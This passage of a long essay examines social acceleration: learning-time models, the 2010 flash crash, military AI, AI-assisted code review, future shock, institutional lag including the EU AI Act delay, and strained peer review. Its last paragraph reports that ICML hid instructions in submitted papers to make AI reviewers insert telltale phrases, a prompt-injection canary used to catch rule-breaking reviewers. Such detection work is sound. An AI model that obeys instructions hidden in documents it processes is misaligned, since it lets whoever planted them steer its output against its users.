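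Fast activities also depend on slow ones. Rosa argues that modern economies could accelerate because law, political institutions and the organisation of industrial work stayed fairly stable. An investor will pay for a factory that takes twenty years to recover its cost only if she can rely on contracts and property rights for that long. If acceleration spreads to these institutions, it could therefore undermine itself. Rosa cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who similarly worried that removing every brake on the market might end in depression and a slower economy.

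### A race between learning and change

A small model shows how learning time and the length of the present interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any study. Suppose that a practice relies on a rule that takes L years to learn. Conditions stay the same for V years and then change abruptly, and people have to learn a new rule from scratch. For the first L years of each period they are still learning. For the remaining V − L years they have a rule that fits. The share of the time during which the rule fits is therefore

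1 − L/V,

provided that V is greater than L. If V is no greater than L, the share is zero, because conditions change again before anyone can use what they have learned.

Suppose people take 5 years to learn a rule that fits new conditions. If conditions last 50 years, the rule fits 90 per cent of the time. If they last 10 years, it fits 50 per cent of the time, and if they last 5, it never fits. The practice stops working once conditions change as fast as people learn, which can happen while both rates are finite.

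Now let V start at 50 years and halve every 20 years, with L still at 5. Treating V as steady around each date gives these results:

| Years from the start | How long conditions last (V) | Share of the time the rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 years | 90% |
| 20 | 25 years | 80% |
| 40 | 12.5 years | 60% |
| 60 | 6.25 years | 20% |
| 66 | about 5 years | about 0% |

The practice in this example fails after 66 years, even though the change is only exponential and V is finite on every date. The share falls by 10 percentage points in the first 20 years and by 40 between years 40 and 60, so people living through the decline could easily think that something new had suddenly gone wrong.

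Slow feedback lengthens L, the time needed to learn. If voters have to watch three governments serve four-year terms before they can judge a policy, L is at least 12 years, and they will never learn to judge it if conditions change at least every 12 years. Intelligence does not help much, because the voters still have to wait for results.

In other respects, the model is too pessimistic. Most changes leave part of the old rule in force. If four-fifths of it still applies and people need to learn only the rest, L drops from five years to one, and at V = 5 the rule fits 80 per cent of the time. This may be one reason so many practices have survived great upheavals.

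Foresight also helps, because people who see a change coming F years ahead can start learning early and shorten the period without a working rule to L − F. This connects the prediction reading to the practice reading, since people who can foresee less have to do more of their learning after the change. But foresight helps less once V is shorter than L, because people then have to prepare for several changes at once. With L = 5 and V = 1, they would always be learning five future rules while practising the current one.

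A minimum generation time, of the kind Ord expects in AI self-improvement, would save a practice only if it kept V above L.

### What nobody has measured

Rosa acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure V for a whole society. Sociologists disagree about what social change is, which indicators to use and which innovations count as fundamental. Rosa quotes the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who called the definition of a rate of change an unsolved problem in the social sciences. The historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen types of social change in four categories of speed, but still concluded that researchers had to rely on intuitions and impressions when studying acceleration.

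A popular argument for acceleration compares how quickly new technologies spread. According to figures that Rosa takes from the anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took barely 4 to reach 50 million connections. Eriksen thought these numbers left no doubt that social change had accelerated in the twentieth century, but Rosa disagrees. Fifty million people were also a larger share of humanity when radio spread than when the internet did. And the figures count how many people had a device or a connection, but don't measure how long their older habits and skills remained useful.

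Rosa's definition in terms of the present still leaves a measurement problem. To measure how long an expectation holds, a researcher has to decide when it has stopped holding, and many expectations fade gradually. This is easier for practices with written rules. For example, a researcher could record how long each edition of a medical guideline stayed in force and compare this with how long doctors took to adopt it. The result would apply only to that guideline, not to society as a whole.

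The Czech sociologist Filip Vostal (2021), in *Social Acceleration*, objects to the dramatic tone of much writing on the subject. He does not deny that modern societies have sped up, but he complains that theorists treat people as passive victims, assume that haste affects everyone alike, and overlook those who enjoy it. He cites time-diary research by Oriel Sullivan and Jonathan Gershuny, who report that total workloads in the United States and Western Europe hardly changed over about fifty years and may have fallen. Vostal also spent about 550 hours observing scientists at two large European research facilities. They nearly always told him they were busy and short of time, but he found they managed their time carefully and only occasionally felt overwhelmed.

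This evidence counts mainly against a general acceleration of the pace of life. It doesn't show whether the scientists' knowledge was going out of date faster. Reports of stress are a poor measure of V, because a person can work the same hours as her grandmother and still have to retrain three times in a career, or be extremely busy with work whose rules have not changed in decades.

Torres considers two further objections serious. Acceleration theorists often write about modernity as a whole, although time pressure varies with age, gender, class and region. They also concentrate on how acceleration alienates people, whereas some political movements want faster change. He mentions demands in Latin America for quicker progress towards social justice. In the model's terms, people who suffer under existing conditions may have good reason to want a shorter V.

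These objections make it hard to defend a single date on which all human practices stop working. The mechanism is easier to defend because it applies to one practice at a time. Whether it affects a particular practice depends on that practice's L and V, which cannot be determined from a general impression that everything is speeding up.

### Ways of escape

If a practice may stop working because V is approaching L, people can learn faster, delegate the task, slow the change or replace the practice.

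Early railway travel is Rosa's best example of people learning to cope. Some of the first passengers became ill from watching the landscape rush past, and many thought they had reached the limit of what the body could stand. Gradually travellers learned to look into the distance instead of at nearby objects, and today many people find trains restful. Rosa warns against mistaking the discomfort of a new speed for a permanent limit. He leaves open whether present anxieties repeat the old reaction or mean that societies have reached a more serious barrier. Von Neumann listed habits alongside reaction times, but habits can clearly change over the years, while reaction times can change very little.

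People can delegate a task to someone or something faster. Von Neumann described the need for this in a short article on atomic defence. He wrote that knowing all fifty of an enemy's possible tricks, and having an answer to each, would not be enough, because the defenders would have to respond almost the instant a trick occurred. He also reported that the capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945. People can work out responses in advance and let machines carry them out, but learning to choose those responses and check the machines also takes time. For some practices, delegation defeats the purpose. If a machine plays chess on someone's behalf, that person gets none of the enjoyment of playing well.

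Von Neumann doubted that anyone could slow the change. He thought useful and dangerous technologies were too closely related for anyone to ban only the dangerous ones for long. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already solved their main problems with one another. He also considered restraint foreign to the spirit of the industrial age. Rosa offers another reason for doubt, which Gros and López-González summarise using his term "dynamic stabilisation". On this view, modern societies have to keep growing, innovating and speeding up to preserve their existing order, so a general slowdown would threaten jobs and public finances as well as profits.

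Partial slowdowns are more realistic. Rosa mentions political moratoria, which give people time to solve a technical, legal or environmental problem before continuing. Slowing down alone is harder, because someone who drops out for several years may return with outdated skills. People's wishes also conflict, since many who want more time for themselves want the supermarket cashier and the tax office to hurry.

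Working more slowly does not by itself make conditions last longer. Vostal observes that both critics and defenders of slowness are often really asking for duration. A university could give its researchers twice as long for each project, but if their methods still went out of date every two years, the longer projects would be worse off. A later article, *A Sociology of Slow Academia* (Vostal, 2026), raises five problems with the call for slowness without rejecting it altogether, and proposes a "responsively stagnant academia" as an alternative.

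The remaining option is to keep the aim of a practice and find another way to achieve it. Families who once kept in touch by letter now do so by telephone, and the skill of writing a good letter has declined without much harm to the families. Von Neumann expected that politics would need new "forms and procedures", but he declined to design them. He wrote that experience showed that most first guesses about how technology will transform society are wrong. He recommended day-to-day judgement and a long series of small, correct decisions. That advice works only while feedback is fast enough for people to see the results of one decision before they have to make the next.

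### When a practice loses its point

Replacing a practice also makes sense only if people still have a use for its aim. The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) examines a case in which they did not, that of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains. When their chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the 1920s, he said of the buffalo's disappearance that "after this nothing happened," and he would say little about the years that followed.

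Taken literally, the remark was false, because Plenty Coups had farmed, led his people and travelled to Washington to defend their land. It could also be read as an expression of grief. Lear suggests another possibility, without claiming to know what Plenty Coups had in mind. The Crow had judged actions by their place in a life of hunting and war, and once that life became impossible, nothing anyone did could count as the kind of event that had mattered.

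Lear's main example is the coup-stick. A Crow warrior who planted his stick in the ground during a battle vowed not to retreat beyond it, and striking an armed enemy with the stick was one of the highest honours he could win. Then the United States confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped them from fighting other tribes. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but without a battle he could not make that vow, so the act no longer counted as brave, or even as a failed attempt at bravery.

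A practice can work badly without having stopped working. An overworked doctor still knows what a thorough examination is and could carry one out if she had more time. More time would not have helped the Crow warrior, who already had all the skill he needed. His conditions had changed once and then stayed the same for decades, so his difficulty did not come from continual change. In the model, V was long, but L no longer mattered because nothing was left for a warrior's rule to fit.

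The Crow lost their way of life through conquest and confinement, not by failing to keep up with technology, although railways and the trade in hides helped to destroy the buffalo herds. Their history shows that a practice can lose its point, but it cannot show that rapid technical change would have the same effect. Technical change would do so only if it removed an activity's purpose as well as making its methods obsolete.

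Plenty Coups trusted that the Crow could live well again, although he did not yet have the concepts to say what living well would mean. Lear calls this response "radical hope." The Crow faced a practical form of the same problem with the Sun Dance, which they had danced to ask for revenge in war. With war coming to an end, they could keep dancing without that purpose, find a new one, or give up the dance. They gave it up around 1875 and began to dance again in 1941, in a form learned from the Shoshone.

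## Human judgement and orientation when events move too fast

A practice can fail over years because people have no time to relearn it, but a person's judgement can fail within minutes, even if she has all the skill her job normally requires. The best-documented case is the flash crash in the American stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

### Twenty minutes on the stock market

The fullest account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American shares and futures. Prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Somebody had exercised judgement beforehand in choosing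 the settings for the company's selling program, which aimed to supply 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same number of contracts, made partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by about 2,000. Because the fund's program followed volume, this trading made it sell faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Then the high-frequency firms began passing contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent,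 and orders waiting to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard acts when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points. During the pause traders can still submit, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

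Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what has gone wrong in a market, and the pause did not stop the seller. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices were rising. So the sale alone could not push the market down once buyers had returned. The pause probably helped mainly by giving buy orders time to accumulate, and most of the traders who responded that quickly must have used computers too.

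In individual shares people had more time to think, and the results were worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to switch off after a sharp fall so that staff could assess the situation. The staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much their firm had lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Waiting was reasonable for each firm, but so many waited at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. A few firms went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Some shares sold for a penny, matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and some buyers paid $100,000 for a single share.

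By about 3 p.m. most prices had recovered. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, but over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. had sold within 10 per cent of that price.

Kirilenko and colleagues found no sign that the high-frequency traders' programs behaved unusually. The relation between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Together, the short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake sell orders that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

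The regulators responded by making traders pause at the same time. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* dates the approval of a further mechanism, "limit up-limit down", to 31 May 2012. This mechanism blocks trades outside a moving price band. The band is 5 per cent for most large companies and 10 per cent for most others, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012). If quotations stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

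Halting trading does not always calm a market. On 24 August 2015 a new rule caused nearly 1,300 halts, most of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who relied on one price to work out another were unable to, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held.

### Price jumps shorter than a reaction

The flash crash lasted minutes. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a preprint of work published in a journal the next year, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for much shorter events in share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern in the other direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day across the market, including one crash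 that took 25 milliseconds.

The sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in markets, in which doubling the size of a move makes it rarer by a fixed factor. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that she is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and act. The researchers inferred that machines alone set prices during events shorter than these thresholds, while people and machines set them together during longer ones.

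Their model suggests why a market of machines might be jumpier. A program that has to act within milliseconds can consider only a few recent price moves. If it considers m of them, the model allows 2^(m+1) strategies. For m = 3 that is 16, so a thousand programs would average more than 60 to a strategy and would often buy or sell together. Typical price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, so a hundredfold increase in traders would make the swings about a hundred times larger. When there are many more strategies than traders, the swings grow only with the square root of the number of traders, and the same increase would make them about ten times larger.

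The model fits the data, but other models might too. The records did not identify the traders, and Johnson and colleagues wanted to see whether other explanations could account for the pattern. In 2012, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed these small crashes to a type of order, permitted by American rules, that can sweep through the offers on an exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the research to 2014 and 2021, also lists the behaviour of human traders as a possible mechanism. A trader can think for ten minutes and then send one very large order that uses up the offers at ten successive prices in a few milliseconds. The length of a crash therefore doesn't show how long anybody thought beforehand, although it does rule out human intervention during the crash.

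### The battlefield singularity

Some Chinese military writers expect war to pass a similar boundary. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes their idea that combat may become too fast for human minds to follow, so that commanders have to leave decisions to machines. This idea applies the practice reading to military command alone. It requires machines that are faster than people but not necessarily more intelligent.

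The idea is part of a wider doctrine. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* says the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is supposed to modernise in three overlapping phases: mechanisation, "informatisation" and "intelligentisation". In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation. Kania (2021) reports that PLA leaders expect artificial intelligence to become as critical to victory as information technology is now.

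It is harder to tell how much of this has happened. *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentised" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) says that the PLA has made AI a priority but that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far it has integrated AI into its forces. The battlefield singularity is therefore still a forecast for command as a whole.

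Air defence offers better evidence about delegation, because armies automated much of it decades ago. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A US Defense Science Board task force later criticised a largely automatic way of operating in which soldiers learned to trust the software. A minute is much longer than human reaction time, so the operators could have refused to fire, but they had no good way to check the computer's classification in that time.

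### Reviewing code that arrives too fast

Software companies now face the same difficulty every day, with lower stakes and much better records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

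The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably did not cause all of it. The researchers' preferred estimate of AI's effect, which removes changes that affected every developer in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

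| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Although the share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Total volume had tripled, so the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Over the same period, the share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, and their number grew about ninefold. People seem to have kept reviewing carefully at their old pace, and to have approved the rest quickly or left it to machines.

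It is unclear whether the code got worse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though their figures show a fall from 91 to 85 per cent. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because the people and programs deciding what to merge have changed. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against a sudden collapse in quality. But the growing volume dilutes the revert rate, and neither measure would reveal a security flaw that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending, so other companies may see smaller gains.

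Academic reviewers may be losing a quick way to judge papers as well as the time to read them. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat length and clear prose as signs of careful work, which was harmless while writing well took effort. Now one author can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, and he expects AI eventually to both write and review the papers. He offers no data, but he identifies a problem that adding reviewers would not solve, because a reviewer who has learned to rely on signs that no longer indicate careful work can misjudge a paper even with plenty of time to read it.

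### Future shock as a causal claim

People also need judgement to plan their lives, and rapid change might harm that judgement in a different way. The American writer Alvin Toffler made the best-known case for this in *Future Shock* (1970). He defined future shock as the stress and disorientation caused by "too much change in too short a time". He based the term on culture shock, which travellers suffer in an unfamiliar society. Unlike travellers, people with future shock cannot go home, because the society they grew up in has changed.

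Toffler proposed that technology shortens the time that things, places, jobs, friendships and ideas last in a person's life, so people face new situations more often. In his account, each new situation puts the body on alert and requires decisions, and people have a limited capacity for both. Beyond this limit they fall ill, become confused or withdraw. He held that the speed of change does harm whatever its direction, so even welcome changes should add to the strain.

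His main medical evidence came from research on life changes. In 1967 the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published a scale based on 394 people's ratings of how much readjustment 43 events require. The death of a spouse scores 100, divorce 73, marriage 50 and Christmas 12. A person's total is the sum of the scores for events in the past year or so. Rahe and his colleagues then collected these totals from more than 2,500 men on three US Navy cruisers before the ships sailed, and compared the totals with the ships' medical records from the following months. Collecting the totals first strengthened the study, because illness during the voyage could not influence the men's recall.

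Toffler reported that the tenth of the men with the most life change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least. Across all the men, the correlation between life change and illness was only 0.118. Squaring this shows that differences in life change accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness. Comparing the extremes makes the effect look larger because it leaves out the four-fifths of the men in between, for whom life-change totals predicted very little. When Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed this research in *Science* in 1976, they found correlations typically below 0.30, or less than 9 per cent of the variation.

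Some items on the scale, such as changes in sleeping and eating habits, are also possible symptoms of illness. A more serious problem for Toffler is a 1975 finding by Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer that undesirable events were associated with distress, while desirable ones mostly were not. If that is right, people suffer mainly from bad events, and the amount of change matters much less than Toffler thought.

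None of this research tested the first step in Toffler's argument, that technology increases the number of changes in a person's life. The sailors all lived through the same period of technological change, and differed in such things as whether they had recently married or lost a parent. Comparing them cannot show what would happen if change sped up for everyone. Toffler's theory might still be true of some people at some speeds of change, but his medical evidence supports only a weak connection between personal upheaval and illness.

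### Worry about AI and its measured effects

AI lets researchers test the theory on a technology that is changing fast. So far they have measured worry much better than its consequences. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American workers, conducted in October 2024 and published in February 2025, about 52 per cent felt worried about how AI might be used at work in future, 36 per cent felt hopeful and 33 per cent felt overwhelmed. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Neither survey shows that the respondents have become ill or can no longer plan. People may worry about AI without changing what they do, or calmly choose a different career because of it.

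Some students seem to be choosing differently. In autumn 2025, about three in five university computing departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey reported a fall in undergraduate enrolment. AI is only one possible reason, since technology companies had also cut jobs and the subject had grown quickly for years. Even if AI caused the entire fall, it would not show that students were disoriented, because avoiding a field whose prospects look worse may be good planning.

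*Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (2025), by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, is one of the better studies on mental health because it follows the same people over time. It uses a German household survey to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020, and finds little evidence of harm to mental health or to satisfaction with life and work. It does find small falls in satisfaction when exposure is measured by workers' own reports. Feeling affected by AI may make people less content, or discontented people may be more inclined to notice AI. The data end two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show how workers have coped with the much faster change since then.

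Experiments on learning have found clearer effects, but mostly from particular tools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam when they had to work alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The harm came from students letting the chatbot do the practice for them, so it would have occurred even if AI had stopped improving that year.

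The study of the software company comes closer to measuring how people learn while the tools keep changing. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when she first used AI and was roughly double its earlier level after nine months. Three new AI models came out during that period, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. If each one had made earlier experience worthless, developers would hardly have had time to benefit from it, so much of what they learned probably carried over. That shortens the learning time in the previous section's model. But He and colleagues could not cleanly separate the effect of experience from that of better AI models, so some of the gain may have required no learning.

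People's own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they estimated that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved since then, but these programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect on their own work, so surveys that ask people whether AI has harmed their learning or concentration need independent checks.

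The five-second pause of 2010 worked because it stopped everyone at once and because the missing buyers could return before it ended. New work kept reaching the code reviewers without a pause, so they approved much of it without comment and left more of it to machines. A commander cannot make the enemy wait while she thinks. Toffler advised people overwhelmed by change in their own lives to keep "stability zones", parts of life they deliberately leave unchanged, such as a marriage, an old car or a yearly holiday in the same place. He thought this would leave them more capacity for the changes they could not avoid.

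## Institutions under rapid change

Many institutions are slow by design. Legislatures debate a bill several times and courts let each side answer the other, because hasty decisions are often bad. Rapid change could break such institutions, and Pedersen, who calculated a date for the singularity, expects collective decisions to fail first. But institutions can also adapt or slow the change.

### A century in a decade

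In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries, inventions and political changes of the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Second World War would have taken about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

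If people's thoughts and conversations also ran ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from uneven acceleration, which Rosa calls desynchronisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops at its real pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect human thinking, learning and negotiation to stay slow, along with anything that runs on a fixed calendar, such as terms of office. If change came ten times faster, a four-year term would span forty years' worth of change, about as much as between 1985, before the World Wide Web, and 2025. Voters would get no say during the term. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and people who will make important decisions need years to learn the background.

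Some official delays are shorter but still harmful. In 2020 the American drug regulator, the FDA, held its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the FDA has to give at least 15 days' public notice. But institutions can also save a lot of time. The same vaccine was authorised less than a year after the virus's genome was published, when vaccines had usually taken about a decade. Companies ran stages of testing in parallel and began manufacturing before they had approval. Much of the usual decade had evidently been spent waiting, which people can reduce without thinking any faster.

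MacAskill and Moorhouse compare growth rates to argue that a compressed century is coming, which the thought experiment alone does not show. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once AI does a large share of research, total effort will grow at closer to the AI rate. They accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too.

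Their proposals assume that some preparations will be too slow once the acceleration has begun. Governments could let civil servants use the strongest AI models, train staff to use them, and simplify hiring. Countries could agree in advance on what would count as the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Rival powers could also promise now to share the gains, because a country that has already won would have no reason to share them. A country that does not know whether it will win should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

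They also want to slow the fastest period of change. A country with a comfortable lead could pause, and compulsory safety testing would delay releases. Their other suggestion is to speed up work on algorithms now, so that fewer easy improvements remain for the explosion. This might lower the peak rate of change, but it would start the explosion sooner and leave less time for every other preparation on their list.

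### When law falls behind

Legal scholars call the lag between a technology and its rules the pacing problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Part of the lag is unavoidable. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that regulators can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

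British law on fertility treatment did catch up. In July 1978 a woman in Oldham gave birth to the first baby conceived by IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. It reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. In the meantime, doctors and scientists ran a voluntary licensing body. The Act created a permanent authority to license clinics and research, so officials could deal with many new techniques without waiting for Parliament. The law was ahead of the science in one respect, because it banned researchers from growing embryos beyond 14 days and nobody came close to that limit until 2016.

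The Act came soon enough, after twelve years, because IVF in 1990 was still recognisably the same procedure as in 1978. In terms of the earlier model, conditions lasted longer than legislators needed to learn about them. If change had been ten times faster, those twelve years would have brought 120 years' worth of it, and the Act might have regulated a procedure that clinics no longer used.

### Europe postpones its own deadline

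The European Union tried to regulate AI early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared between those dates, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act's most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

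Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. According to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

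There is good evidence that the European institutions lacked capacity. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. The Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that these were still in draft when the Omnibus came out.

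Companies and governments also lobbied for changes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that machinery containing AI was exempted from having to satisfy two sets of rules at once after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is not a strong source for who influenced whom, but unfinished standards alone would not explain an exemption for one industry.

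The delay can be defended as prudent because companies cannot follow standards that do not exist. If the EU had enforced the old date, careful companies would have spent money on measures they might have had to redo. The Act also remained in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that its general application date stayed the same, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. The missing standards therefore seem to best explain the delay, while lobbying seems to best explain the machinery exemption. By July 2026 postponement was sensible, but only because the EU had set a date that it could not prepare for in time.

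The legislators moved quickly, taking about eight months on the Omnibus, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, talks failed in late April, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted it on 29 June. Postponing a duty is much easier than designing one, but the comparison suggests that a close deadline can make a slow institution hurry. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates, which keeps the pressure of a deadline.

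### Peer review gets new rules

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it without pay. This system is under strain at the large AI conferences, because their field is growing fast and its members were among the first to write with AI. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, so if each paper needed four reviews, the average reviewer had to write about four. For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading conference, reviewers had an average of five papers to judge in two weeks, which one of the organisers said was much more than in the past.

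Some reviewers used AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs ran its detection software on about 75,800 reviews for that meeting and classified 21 per cent as entirely AI-written, compared with about 1 per cent of the papers. The exact figures are uncertain, because Pangram sells the detector and all detectors make errors. But the large difference makes sense, since papers carry their authors' names, while reviews are anonymous.

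Conferences can usually find more reviewers by requiring authors to review. This works as long as the number of authors grows along with the number of papers. If one person uses AI to write ten papers instead of one, the conference needs forty reviews instead of four but has no additional reviewer. Several institutions have therefore limited what one person can submit:

- The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher since September 2025. It had seen some submit more than forty in a single round.
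- The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, announced in October 2025 that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them.
- The 2026 IJCAI conference charged $100 for a paper if any of its authors had also submitted another.

Some conferences changed the rules for reviewers. In 2026, ICML let some reviewers use AI and had others promise not to. It then hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI model insert particular phrases into its review. The organisers caught about 500 reviewers who had broken the promise and rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The AAAI conference instead gave each paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones.

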